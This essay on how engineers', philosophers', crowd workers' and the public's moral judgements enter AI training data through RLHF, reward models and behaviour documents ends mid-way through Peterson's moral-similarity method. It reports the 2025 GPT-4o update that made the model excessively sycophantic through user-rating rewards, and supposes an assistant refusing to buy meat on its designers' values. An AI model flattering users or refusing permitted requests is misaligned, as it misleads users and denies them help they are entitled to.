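# Engineers' and Philosophers' Moral Judgements in AI Alignment Data

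## How moral judgements enter an AI system's objective

Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system act in accordance with human values. Engineers cannot write most values down as a formula, so they collect human judgements and train the system to match them. A judgement may be a label ("this action is wrong"), a rating, or a choice between two chatbot answers. Training adjusts the system to do better on an objective, which is the standard the engineers have set. Once moral judgements are part of that objective, they can affect how the system treats everyone who later uses it.

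Annotators supply the judgements. They are typically crowd workers, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Developers hire these workers through online labour platforms, and they usually have no training in ethics. The computer scientists and engineers who build the system choose the workers and write their instructions. A few researchers have gone to philosophers instead. The philosopher Martin Peterson, for example, has collected judgements of moral cases, which are short descriptions of situations, from philosophers and from engineering students. Others would give the general public the final say. Whether it matters which group does the judging depends on how a judgement of a case comes to influence the finished model.

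### From one moral case to a trained model

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I've had a diagnosis and I don't want my mother to find out. She opens the insurance letters. Help me keep it from her." The model produces two responses. Response A explains how to redirect the letters and suggests a cover story for the hospital appointments. Response B declines to help hide the diagnosis and offers to help plan a conversation with the mother.

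The dominant method for turning judgements of such responses into chatbot behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. Annotators first rank the responses. Where several people have judged the same pair, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model on the resulting rankings, and finally uses the reward model to train the chatbot.

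A reward model is a separate model whose only output is a score. It is trained on the annotators' choices until the responses they preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The training uses a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. The chatbot generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If annotators choose A over B, answers that put a user's privacy first are favoured slightly more, and this can extend to requests about a pregnancy or a debt. A single label among many thousands has little effect, but a consistent lean across similar cases can matter. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on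 the annotators' choices, but the judgements matter in the same way.

### Five points at which values enter

Someone must first supply the cases for the dataset. An engineer might draw requests from an existing product's logs, which favours the requests users make most often. A philosopher might write cases in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user is 15 or 35, to find out which features matter morally. Crowd workers supply cases when developers pay them to converse with a model, and members of the public supply them by using it. The wording of a case also matters. "Keep it from her" invites a judgement about deceit, while "keep my medical records private" invites one about rights, though the user may want the same help. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers about choices of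 this kind. They found that annotation teams often treat these choices as defaults and that published studies often don't report them.

The instructions come next, and Coyne shows that their phrasing matters a great deal. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" is guessing at the developer's view. An annotator asked whether most people would find a response offensive is reporting on the community, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce it is closer to making a decision. The same person could pick B under one question and A under another. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were told to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne objects that such wording leaves annotators unsure whose standard to apply. In the diagnosis case it also leaves open who is owed the truth, since response A is truthful to the user but helps the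 user mislead the mother. A philosopher might distinguish lying from helping someone else to lie, while an engineer might prefer a rule that annotators can apply quickly and consistently.

Developers now also write principles for the model itself in behaviour documents, which state how the model should behave. The main examples here are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. The honesty principles in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* cover only what the model itself asserts. Its principles on avoiding harm and its broader values determine whether the model should help a user deceive a third person. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage the involvement of parents or other trusted adults when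 credible risks arise. The best response to the diagnosis case could therefore depend on the user's age, which the request does not give.

A written principle can enter the objective without a human labeller applying it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses against written principles, and its choices replace those of annotators in training. One principle in a comparison of constitutions from Anthropic (2023) reads, "Choose the response that least encourages users to hurt or harm themselves or others." Whoever wrote that sentence can influence the choice between a great many pairs of responses without labelling any. Scale was part of the method's appeal. On an earlier page, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic argued that crowd workers would struggle to keep up with, or fully understand, responses as they grew in number and complexity.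 However, the people who write a principle do not control all of its effects. As Coyne points out, the model's understanding of a word like "harm" comes from the vast body of text on which it first trained, so the result mixes the writers' preferences with moral attitudes already in that text.

Many people help write behaviour documents. OpenAI reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that dozens of people have contributed text, that anyone at the company may propose changes, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. It also argues that a model cannot determine through intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values, which is a reason to expect that people will keep making these choices as models improve. It is harder to establish how much any one sentence affects a model's behaviour. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as the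 documents describe.

The third point is the selection of annotators. All ten researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had faced this choice, and it was the biggest decision in that stage of their projects. They tended to regard human experts as the gold standard, though seven said that cost, time or similar limits kept them from using experts regularly. They worked in fields such as law and education, where it is fairly clear who the experts are. It is less clear for a concealed diagnosis, where a moral philosopher, a doctor and someone who has hidden an illness from a parent could each claim relevant knowledge.

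Engineers can also bring their own values into labels that other people supply, through their choice of labellers. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers, when hiring labellers for InstructGPT, tended to pass over candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and that they wrote "we are aligning to our preferences". In 2022, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. But they kept a chat channel open for discussing hard cases, and Coyne suggests that this diluted the workers' judgement with the researchers' own. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees reported that some crowd workers use a language model to produce their answers, in which case the label does not record the judgement of the person recruited.

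Moral judgements enter most visibly through labelling. A philosopher might ask whether the mother has any claim to know and whether the cover story is worse than silence. A crowd worker may think of their own parent, or may have only a minute for the case because many more are waiting. Engineers often label a small share of the cases themselves and check other people's labels against their own. Members of the public can contribute judgements through the rating buttons in a product, sometimes with large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the changes included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the update made the model excessively sycophantic, which the Model Spec explicitly discouraged, and that OpenAI named the ratings as a contributing cause. Such ratings also come only from the product's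 users, so the user who wanted a cover story can reward response A, but the mother has no way to rate it.

The last point is aggregation, the rule that turns many judgements into one label or score. Suppose that ten annotators judge the pair and six choose A. Under majority rule the label is A, and the four dissenting judgements are not recorded. The developer could instead keep the share, 0.6, as a measure of how contested the case is. If two annotators who chose A were replaced by two who chose B, the majority label would flip, while the share would move only to 0.4. The developer could also leave the case out. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, excluded samples with high disagreement. Engineers usually choose among these options, often as a technical matter, but the choice also has a moral side, to which philosophers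 and voting theorists can contribute. Coyne thinks the right rule depends on why the developer consulted annotators. Their disagreement is statistical noise if they stand in for the designers, but if they are there to reveal a community's standards, the developer needs to measure the spread of opinion.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Annotation teams commonly judge the quality of labels by how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who label at random will still agree on some cases. Kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

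kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 cases. Each calls 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable, and they agree on 80. By chance alone, both would say "acceptable" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the cases and "unacceptable" for another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the annotators achieved, which is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

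The same 80 agreements can produce a much lower kappa. If each annotator calls 90 of the 100 cases acceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11, which means the annotators agree slightly less than they would by chance. This matters for moral datasets in which most cases are easy.

Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have no settled threshold for "good" agreement, and that agreement does not establish correctness, since annotators may all share the same flawed assumption. High agreement within groups can also hide disagreement between them. If five engineers agreed closely about the diagnosis case and five philosophers agreed closely on the opposite verdict, kappa within each group would still be high.

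### Carelessness, wording and values

Annotators may disagree about the diagnosis case because some were careless. An annotator might have been tired, or might have seen the word "diagnosis" and chosen the more cautious response without reading either. Harvey and colleagues class this as error, and the remedies are giving feedback, retraining annotators or removing careless ones.

Annotators can also disagree because the wording is ambiguous. The instruction "choose the better response" does not say better for whom, and the case does not give the user's age or name the illness. One annotator may picture a frightened teenager and another an adult with an intrusive mother, yet they may agree on what each of those people is owed. Better instructions or a fuller case would resolve this disagreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by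 rejecting annotators' work and withholding their pay, which would not resolve it.

Some disagreement remains even when everyone has read carefully and pictured the same situation. One annotator may think that an adult's medical privacy outweighs a parent's wish to know, while another thinks that families should not keep such things from each other. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping. Some evidence suggests that careful, well-informed people still disagree for personal reasons. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found only low to moderate agreement even among experts who had devised the rating scheme themselves. These experts were rating the quality of arguments, so the result applies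 to moral cases only by analogy.

Researchers can separate the three causes to some extent. They can add the missing facts and see whether the disagreement goes away. They can also give the same annotator the same case some weeks later, since a careless answer is more likely to change than a considered one. Such repeat tests are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting one, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing.

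Only a difference in values raises the question of whose values should count. A careless label is a mistake by the annotator's own standards, and an annotator who misread a case would change the label after understanding it. If philosophers made fewer of these mistakes than crowd workers, that would be a reason to give crowd workers better training or more time. A difference in values would remain even then, so any label that favours one side reflects somebody's decision. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for subjective disagreement as well as for ambiguity. In a moral case, however, if the instructions are clear enough to produce agreement, the person who writes them may simply be the one making that decision.

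How much this matters in practice depends on two claims. The first is that engineers, philosophers, crowd workers and the wider public judge moral cases differently as groups, in ways that carelessness and wording do not explain. The difference has to be systematic; *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. The second is that the difference survives screening, aggregation and any additions from a behaviour document, and so reaches the model. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, philosophers and engineers might disagree sharply about the diagnosis case while a line in a behaviour document determines the chatbot's answer. Surveys and experiments on people can test the first claim, but testing the second requires comparing models whose training differs only in who supplied the judgements.

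## Arguments over whose moral judgement should count

In the diagnosis case, suppose that most philosophers choose response B, which declines to help hide the illness, while most engineers choose response A, which supplies a cover story. The developer has to decide whose choices to train on. One reason to use the philosophers' labels would be that philosophers are more likely to be right about such cases. But the developer might also think that the people the model will affect are entitled to decide, even if they sometimes decide badly, just as a patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is a better judge of whether it is worth the risk.

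The philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two senses of "authority". In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she notes that physicists are authorities because they know more about physics, while political authorities are the people who get to decide. Doubting a physicist's authority therefore means asking whether the physicist knows the subject, while doubting a legislator's means asking how the legislator came to have the power.

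Annotators' labels involve both kinds of authority, because a label records which response the annotator thinks is better and also helps determine how the model treats other people. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, draw a similar distinction between arguments about AI values. An instrumental argument for letting a certain group decide is that the results will be better, while a non-instrumental argument is that it would be wrong for anyone else to decide, whatever the results.

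### Philosophers as trained judges

When Peter Singer began his career, leading philosophers tended to deny that their training gave them any moral expertise. C. D. Broad, for one, wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, answered with an argument that can be set out as follows:

1. Where a society's moral code is imperfect or disputed, people have to work out for themselves what is right.
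2. Working it out takes relevant facts, a way of combining them with one's moral views, and some protection against one's own bias.
3. People who know moral concepts and arguments well, and who have plenty of time, will do this better than people who don't.
4. Moral philosophers usually have that knowledge and time.
5. Therefore, moral philosophers can be expected to reach well-founded conclusions more often than most people.

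Singer's example is whether to eat meat. A person needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether giving up meat would produce more food or less. The person must then combine these facts with a moral view, perhaps by comparing the suffering and happiness each choice would cause, or by weighing duties against each other. A liking for meat can bias the result at any stage.

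Singer was also answering Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so that an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer agreed that caring is essential but thought Ryle had chosen easy cases. Honesty is fairly simple until it conflicts with something else, as when you must decide whether to tell a rich man he has overpaid you or give the money to famine relief. The diagnosis case is similarly difficult because the user's privacy conflicts with honesty towards the mother. In a lecture looking back on the period, Singer (2024) presents the article as part of a startling change in moral philosophy since 1969.

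Another argument for using philosophers' judgements is that they should be more consistent, because philosophers practise spotting fallacies and distinguishing cases that look alike. Consistent labels give a model a clearer pattern to learn, so philosophers' labels should make better training data. Experiments on order effects, in which people judge a case differently because of the one they saw before it, test whether philosophers are more consistent. Even if they are, their labels could still be inaccurate. An annotator who always sides with parents against their adult children is consistent but misjudges every case in which the parents are wrong.

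### The missing independent check

McGrath objects to treating philosophers as experts because she thinks nobody can check their results independently. She tells Pierson and Gibert that a person who knows no meteorology can still find out which forecaster is reliable by going outside to see whether it rains. A customer who can't make shoes can tell which cobbler makes good ones. But Singer's utilitarian theory and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's Kantian one will conflict on some cases, and an outsider can only decide between them by using his or her own moral judgement.

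In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) explains that people tend to see moral insight in those who already agree with them, and rarely in those whose conclusions they often reject. This makes moral experts hardest to find for the people who most need them, because people with poor judgement will choose advisers who share their mistakes.

Selecting annotators raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's researchers compared InstructGPT candidates' answers with their own and passed over those who agreed with them too rarely. Such a test can use independently established answers when the question is factual, but for the diagnosis case the researchers could only use their own answer or somebody else's.

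McGrath leaves open the possibility that some people have better moral judgement than others. If I have often disagreed with you and usually come round to your view after reflection, I have some reason to trust you on the next question. Pierson and Gibert suggest extending this test to history. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepts that this record counts in favour of utilitarianism, but says it would have to be compared with the records of other schools. She also mentions looser feedback, such as unrest in an unjust society. These checks provide some evidence, but they are slow, and people must still rely on present moral views to judge who was right. They are therefore of little use to a developer who must soon choose between two groups of annotators.

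In *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters*, a recent attempt to answer the sceptics, Lohmar argues that people have strong moral reasons to try to identify moral experts. Lohmar also observes that critics have discussed the problems with moral expertise far more than anyone has built the positive case. However, people could have these reasons and still lack a way of recognising moral experts.

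### Disagreement and skill in argument

Philosophers' disagreements also count against deferring to them. In later work Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: logical reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant facts, and time to reflect. When Pierson and Gibert put this list to McGrath, McGrath replied that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet the criteria as well as anyone could, yet they disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so at least some of them must be wrong. The PhilPapers survey, which asks philosophers for their views, shows how divided they are. In discussing AI, *Against Coercion* (2026) says that there is currently no list of values on which moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would all agree.

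A defender of philosophers can reply that philosophers who disagree about theories may still agree about particular cases. A utilitarian might choose B because the cover story would do harm, and a Kantian might choose it because the cover story is deceitful. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that philosophers do agree about cases. It is also weakest for hard cases, where developers most want help.

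Skill in argument also does not guarantee accurate judgement. A valid argument that starts from a false moral premise can leave its author confident in a false conclusion. McGrath makes a similar criticism of reflective equilibrium, the method by which many philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements of cases until the two fit together. She argues that a person can apply the method impeccably and still reason badly about morality, because the result depends on the judgements they started with. Gibert points out that philosophers are also rewarded in their careers for raising new objections to accepted views, which is not the same as being rewarded for being right.

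The more modest claim that philosophers are well placed to find out what a principle implies survives these objections. If an annotator says that adults may always keep medical facts from their families, a philosopher can ask whether this includes an infectious disease, and the annotator may then revise the principle. Anyone can see that the question is useful without first deciding that the philosopher has better moral judgement.

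McGrath separates pure moral deference, in which I accept your verdict because your moral judgement is better, from impure deference, in which I accept it because you know more facts. A student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst is deferring in the impure sense, relying on the professor's knowledge of history. Much of Singer's argument concerns information and time, and a developer could give both to crowd workers. If philosophers still judged differently from crowd workers who had the same facts and as much time to think, the difference would have to come from the philosophers' training, the kind of people who become philosophers, or their values.

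People are also uneasy about taking moral verdicts on trust. McGrath imagines a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. This seems odd, whereas turning left because she has a better sense of direction does not. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats the contrast as a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If such answers exist, we would expect some people to know them better than others. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people are suspicious of moral deference for the same reason they are suspicious of any deference to an equal. For example, two people looking out of the same window have no reason to defer to each other about the weather.

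On that account, the unease doesn't prove that moral experts don't exist. But McGrath identifies a problem with deferring even to an expert who is right: the person who defers usually doesn't understand why the verdict is true, and so can't act for the reasons that make the action right. Preference data similarly record that a philosopher chose B, but not why. A developer who wanted a model to give users the reasons would have to collect those too.

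### What engineers can claim

The argument for giving engineers' judgement more weight rests on their technical knowledge. How a system ought to behave depends partly on what it can do and how it fails, which engineers know best. In the diagnosis case, an engineer may know that the model can't verify the user's age, or that a model trained to write cover stories about illness will also write them for people who are hiding something worse. Someone who assumes the system is reliable could approve a rule that works badly in practice.

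The philosopher Iason Gabriel gives a further reason to take technical knowledge seriously. In a 2020 paper on AI and values, he argues that the way engineers build a system may limit which values they can put into it. A system that learns by maximising a reward fits more easily with moral theories on which people should maximise something, such as happiness, than with rights, which forbid certain actions even when the total benefit would be greater. Engineers may therefore see that a method favours one family of moral theories before anyone labels a case.

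However, all of this is factual knowledge, which engineers can pass on in a briefing. It gives other judges a reason to consult them, as the student consults the history professor. Someone can know that a cover-story rule will spread to other requests without knowing how much privacy is worth compared with honesty. A defender might answer that facts and values are hard to separate in practice, since people who work with a system every day notice problems that no briefing would list. That is a good argument for having engineers present when others judge the cases.

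Another argument for letting engineers decide an AI system's values is that they are professionally responsible for its harms, and people who must answer for a product's harms should control what it does. But engineers also answer to an employer with something to sell. In the diagnosis case, the user is a customer and the mother is not, so a company gains more by pleasing the user. The GPT-4o update showed how a signal from satisfied users can move a model away from the company's written principles. The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* accepts that AI ethics needs virtuous computer scientists but argues that they also need companies that welcome moral judgement. It claims that OpenAI, for example, pushed out many programmers who held to its founding ideals as it became more commercial.

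Engineers could reply that doctors also work under financial pressure, yet nobody concludes that doctors should leave medical decisions to others. But patients can rely on doctors partly because of licensing, courts and outside review. The comparison supports giving engineers discretion within similar checks that engineers would not control. Responsibility also gives an engineer a strong claim to refuse to build something harmful, but a much weaker claim to settle a moral question for everyone else.

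The remaining argument is that someone has to choose a model's values, and developers already do so in practice, so they should do it openly. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that explicit methods can be easier to inspect and challenge than values hidden in many annotators' choices. It also questions whether those choices represent the public, since a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget paid for.

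Critics object that developers have no mandate from the people they affect. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, reports the worry that a small group will determine the values of a powerful system that affects people who don't share them. A small workforce can also fail to notice its own assumptions because all its members hold them. Some AI researchers share this discomfort. Steingrüber and Baum quote the team behind Delphi, a system trained on moral judgements, who thought that imposing their own value choices was "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone."

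Writing values down has an advantage over leaving them implicit in the data, because it lets people criticise them. But outsiders who can read a rule may still have no power to change it. Because engineers set the values, they ought to explain them, but it does not follow that they ought to choose them.

### Gabriel's case for fair principles

Gabriel's 2020 argument changes the task. Rather than ask which group knows the true morality, he asks how people who disagree can find principles for AI that all of them could regard as fair. The argument has this form:

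1. People hold reasonable but conflicting moral views, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree.
2. Building one contested moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it.
3. People are free and equal, so nobody should impose values on others in this way.
4. Therefore, developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while they continue to disagree about morality.

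He considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, or principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate, since a religious believer may value them because life is sacred and someone else because they prevent suffering. Another comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. In the diagnosis case, the person choosing a rule would not know whether they were the patient or the mother. People could also combine their views more directly, through voting and public discussion.

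Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, argues that people who agree on a general principle often disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Nearly everyone might accept that an AI system should respect both privacy and honesty but still disagree about the cover story. Robinson sees the same weakness in the veil of ignorance. Someone might argue that people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimise total harm and give no special protection to their own passengers. Others could dispute whether rational people would choose this, or ask why it should bind actual people, most of whom might prefer a car that protects its passengers.

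Robinson therefore treats both kinds of agreement as a first step, which resolves the disputes it can and leaves the rest for another method. That seems fair, since Gabriel's principles could rule out some responses, such as telling the user how to threaten the mother, but would not determine whether A or B is better.

Gabriel's argument also gives only limited support to raw public opinion. He warns that people sometimes want to harm others, or want less than they deserve because they have grown used to having little. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats human preferences as evidence about how to align a system, but rejects them as the final standard. On either account, a majority of thumbs-up ratings would not be enough to settle how a system should be aligned.

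### When the majority is wrong

The obvious objection to giving the public the final say is that it makes mistakes. *Position* points out that majorities have supported discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate process can produce bad ones. People may also lack relevant facts. For example, an annotator who doesn't know that a hidden illness is infectious may choose A and regret it later.

One reply is that large groups can be accurate even when their members are only moderately reliable. Condorcet's jury theorem says that when voters choose independently between a correct and an incorrect option, and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. The majority of five philosophers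 who were each right 70% of the time would be right about 84% of the time, so a large group of less reliable judges could do better than a small panel of more reliable ones.

Steingrüber and Baum explain why this doesn't settle the matter. Real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Annotators who share a culture may share its mistakes, and if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right only about 2% of the time. Versions of the theorem with weaker conditions exist, but someone would have to show that moral annotation meets them. The theorem could also support relying on a large group of philosophers. It also assumes there is a correct answer, which is in tension with the moral uncertainty that leads many people to favour a vote.

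People may also know their own interests better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that experts' biases could disadvantage certain groups, and that members of those groups would be unlikely to disadvantage themselves. But they warn that defenders of democratic methods must show that these methods avoid bias and address cases in which people seem to have voted against their own interests.

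Another reply is that people are entitled to take part in decisions about the powers that govern them, even when they are wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because the people a majority harms have claims too. The idea that nobody may impose on others is also a reason to limit what a majority can decide. For example, a majority could reasonably choose A over B, but it couldn't fairly decide that only men's medical secrets deserve protection.

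### Coercion and the option to leave

Steingrüber and Baum think that the best non-instrumental case for democratic methods rests on concerns about coercion. For example, if an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers consider this wrong, and people can only shop through that assistant, the designers have restricted what people can do. To use this against expert control, a defender of democratic methods has to show that such restrictions can amount to coercion, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

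Each step is open to challenge. Users who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to a shop, are not coerced, just as customers are not coerced by a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Experts could therefore avoid much of the problem if people could choose among systems with different values. A democratic process also needs rules, such as equal votes or open discussion, that some people may reasonably reject. If people agree only on a bare minimum of values, the designers will have to add others, which brings back the worry about coercion.

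Being able to switch chatbots protects users better than it protects anyone else. In the diagnosis case, the patient can try another chatbot if one refuses to write the cover story, but the mother has no such choice when a chatbot agrees to write it. A market that offered chatbots with every possible set of values would make it easier for patients to find one that helps deceive her. Her interests need some protection in the rules that apply to all the systems, or in how developers choose the judges.

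Experts might also try to justify a decision without a vote by using a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", multiplies each moral view's score for an option by the probability that the view is correct, adds up the results, and selects the option with the highest total. Suppose a developer gives 60% probability to a view that puts privacy first, which scores A at 10 and B at 6, and 40% to a view that condemns deceiving family members, which scores A at −20 and B at 5. A's total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and B's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, so the rule selects B even though A scores higher on the more probable view. But someone has to choose the probabilities and put rival moral views on a common scale, and people who disagree about the case may disagree about those numbers too.

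### Which question each argument answers

Several of these arguments could be sound at once, because they support different conclusions.

| Argument | Question it addresses | What it would show if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers have training, time and information | Who is likelier to be right | Their labels are better evidence about hard cases |
| Philosophers judge more consistently | Who is likelier to be right, but only indirectly | Their labels contradict each other less |
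| Engineers know how the system fails | Who is likelier to be right about consequences | Other judges should have the engineers' information |
| Engineers are responsible for the system | Who is entitled to decide | Engineers may refuse to build some things |
| Engineers fix the values anyway | Neither | Engineers should publish and explain their choices |
| Large groups are accurate | Who is likelier to be right | A big, independent and competent public can beat a small panel |
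| Principles should be fair to people who disagree | Who is entitled to decide | No group may simply impose its own doctrine |
| People should not face unjustified coercion | Who is entitled to decide | People who can't avoid a system need a say in it |

Singer and Gabriel answer different questions, and the debate goes wrong when an answer to one is used as an objection to the other. Evidence that philosophers judge cases more accurately would not refute Gabriel, and evidence that the public wants a say would not refute Singer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes which objectives are correct from who has the right to set them, but it treats legitimacy as whether people in fact accept an authority as justified. Surveys can measure that, but it differs from Gabriel's question about fairness, because people may accept an unfair arrangement when they know of no alternative, or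 reject a fair one because it went against them.

Whether some people have moral expertise may still affect who should decide. Steingrüber and Baum hold that certainty about the right moral rule would justify imposing it, and that democratic approval matters because nobody has that certainty. Gabriel thinks that even well-founded confidence in a moral theory would not justify imposing it, because other people could reasonably remain unconvinced. Very strong evidence of moral expertise could therefore in principle weaken the public's claim to decide if Steingrüber and Baum are right, but not if Gabriel is. Even on Gabriel's view, the public would still have good reason to listen to the experts.

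The distinction also affects how a developer should count labels. Robinson compares three disagreements. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and they need a fair compromise. If Emma thinks she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity and Fred disagrees, it isn't obvious whether an AI system should treat their views as evidence, look for a compromise, or apply a moral principle directly.

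Suppose again that six of ten annotators choose A. A developer who treats the labels as evidence should give more weight to reliable annotators, if they can be identified, and can ignore anyone who misread the case. A developer who treats them as votes should normally count each person equally, and should worry that none of the ten was in the mother's position. The same labels could justify A on one approach and B on the other. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues that combining people's views cannot avoid deep moral commitments, and the choice between these two approaches is an example.

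### Dividing the work

Each group has something to contribute, so the work could be divided among them. Philosophers would write and organise the cases, members of the public would judge them, and engineers would train the model on the results. Steingrüber and Baum separate the task of reaching a verdict into identifying the relevant reasons, deciding how strong each one is, and combining them. In the diagnosis case, philosophers might list medical privacy, the mother's claim to honesty, the patient's age and any risk to others. Members of the public would decide how much each reason matters. Engineers would then test whether the trained model follows those judgements in new cases.

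This arrangement gives philosophers the work they can most plausibly claim to do well, without anyone having to prove that their verdicts are better. It also lets affected people decide how to weigh one value against another. But whoever writes the cases has a lot of influence, and can present the same request as a matter of privacy or of deceit. Philosophers could also leave out a consideration that would change people's minds. The public should therefore be able to add cases and reasons, and the organisers should test several wordings and publish any differences. Steingrüber and Baum mention a version in which the public identifies the reasons and experts add any that are missing.

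The scheme may also require engineers to make decisions that are not purely technical, such as what to do with a 55% majority, how to handle cases that nobody judged, and how much weight to give the public's verdicts compared with the rest of the training data. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have set up processes for democratic deliberation about values, but neither has fully incorporated the results into its models. The public's role is only advisory if engineers can set the results aside without explanation.

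Paying crowd workers for labels does not amount to public participation. According to MINT Research's summary, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov conclude that where people reasonably disagree, none of crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI gives sufficient grounds for thinking a model's answers correct or makes those answers politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these methods are ways of putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could choose the values first. Both points count against treating annotators as representatives of the public. Even if the workers are competent and the training succeeds, the people affected have not chosen the workers or taken part themselves.

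A mixed scheme also needs a rule for conflicts between its parts. Some versions let experts veto reasons that the public has given. If philosophers may overrule the public because they see moral truth more clearly, McGrath's objection still applies in full. They have a better case for sending back a judgement that contradicts another or depends on a factual mistake, because the public can recognise these problems and judge again. Gabriel's argument gives a reason to block a verdict that denies somebody's basic rights, even if the public would repeat it, but a court, panel or company must then decide whether a right is at stake. Steingrüber and Baum leave open which decisions should go to experts and which to the public, and under what conditions such a mixture would work.

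## Moral-similarity studies of philosophers and engineering students

Martin Peterson of Texas A&M University surveyed philosophers and engineering students, mainly asking them how morally similar two cases about technology are. He used their answers to draw a map that places similar cases close together, and he argues that such a map can help a person or a machine decide what to do in a new case.

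### From ratings to a map

*Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morality"; Peterson, 2017) starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. Peterson argues that nobody knows for certain which general theory of right action is true, so people with a practical problem can't simply apply the correct one. Medical ethicists often weigh several narrower principles against each other instead, but Peterson objects that "weighing" makes sense for physical objects and quickly becomes vague in ethics. He wants to replace it with judgements of similarity.

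The geometry comes from the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who represents concepts as regions in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, explain the idea with colours and birds. Light blue lies close to ice blue and far from mahogany red. A child calls a penguin a bird without needing a definition of "bird", because the penguin is more like a crow than like a typical fish. Peterson treats a moral principle the same way, as a region of similar cases.

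His method has five steps:

1. Write moral cases of about 100 to 200 words each.
2. Ask people how morally similar the cases in each pair are, and average their ratings. Ten cases make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. Turn the averages into a map with multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places the cases as points so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible.
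4. Pick at least one paradigm case for each moral principle, meaning a case to which the principle clearly applies.
5. For any other case, apply the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

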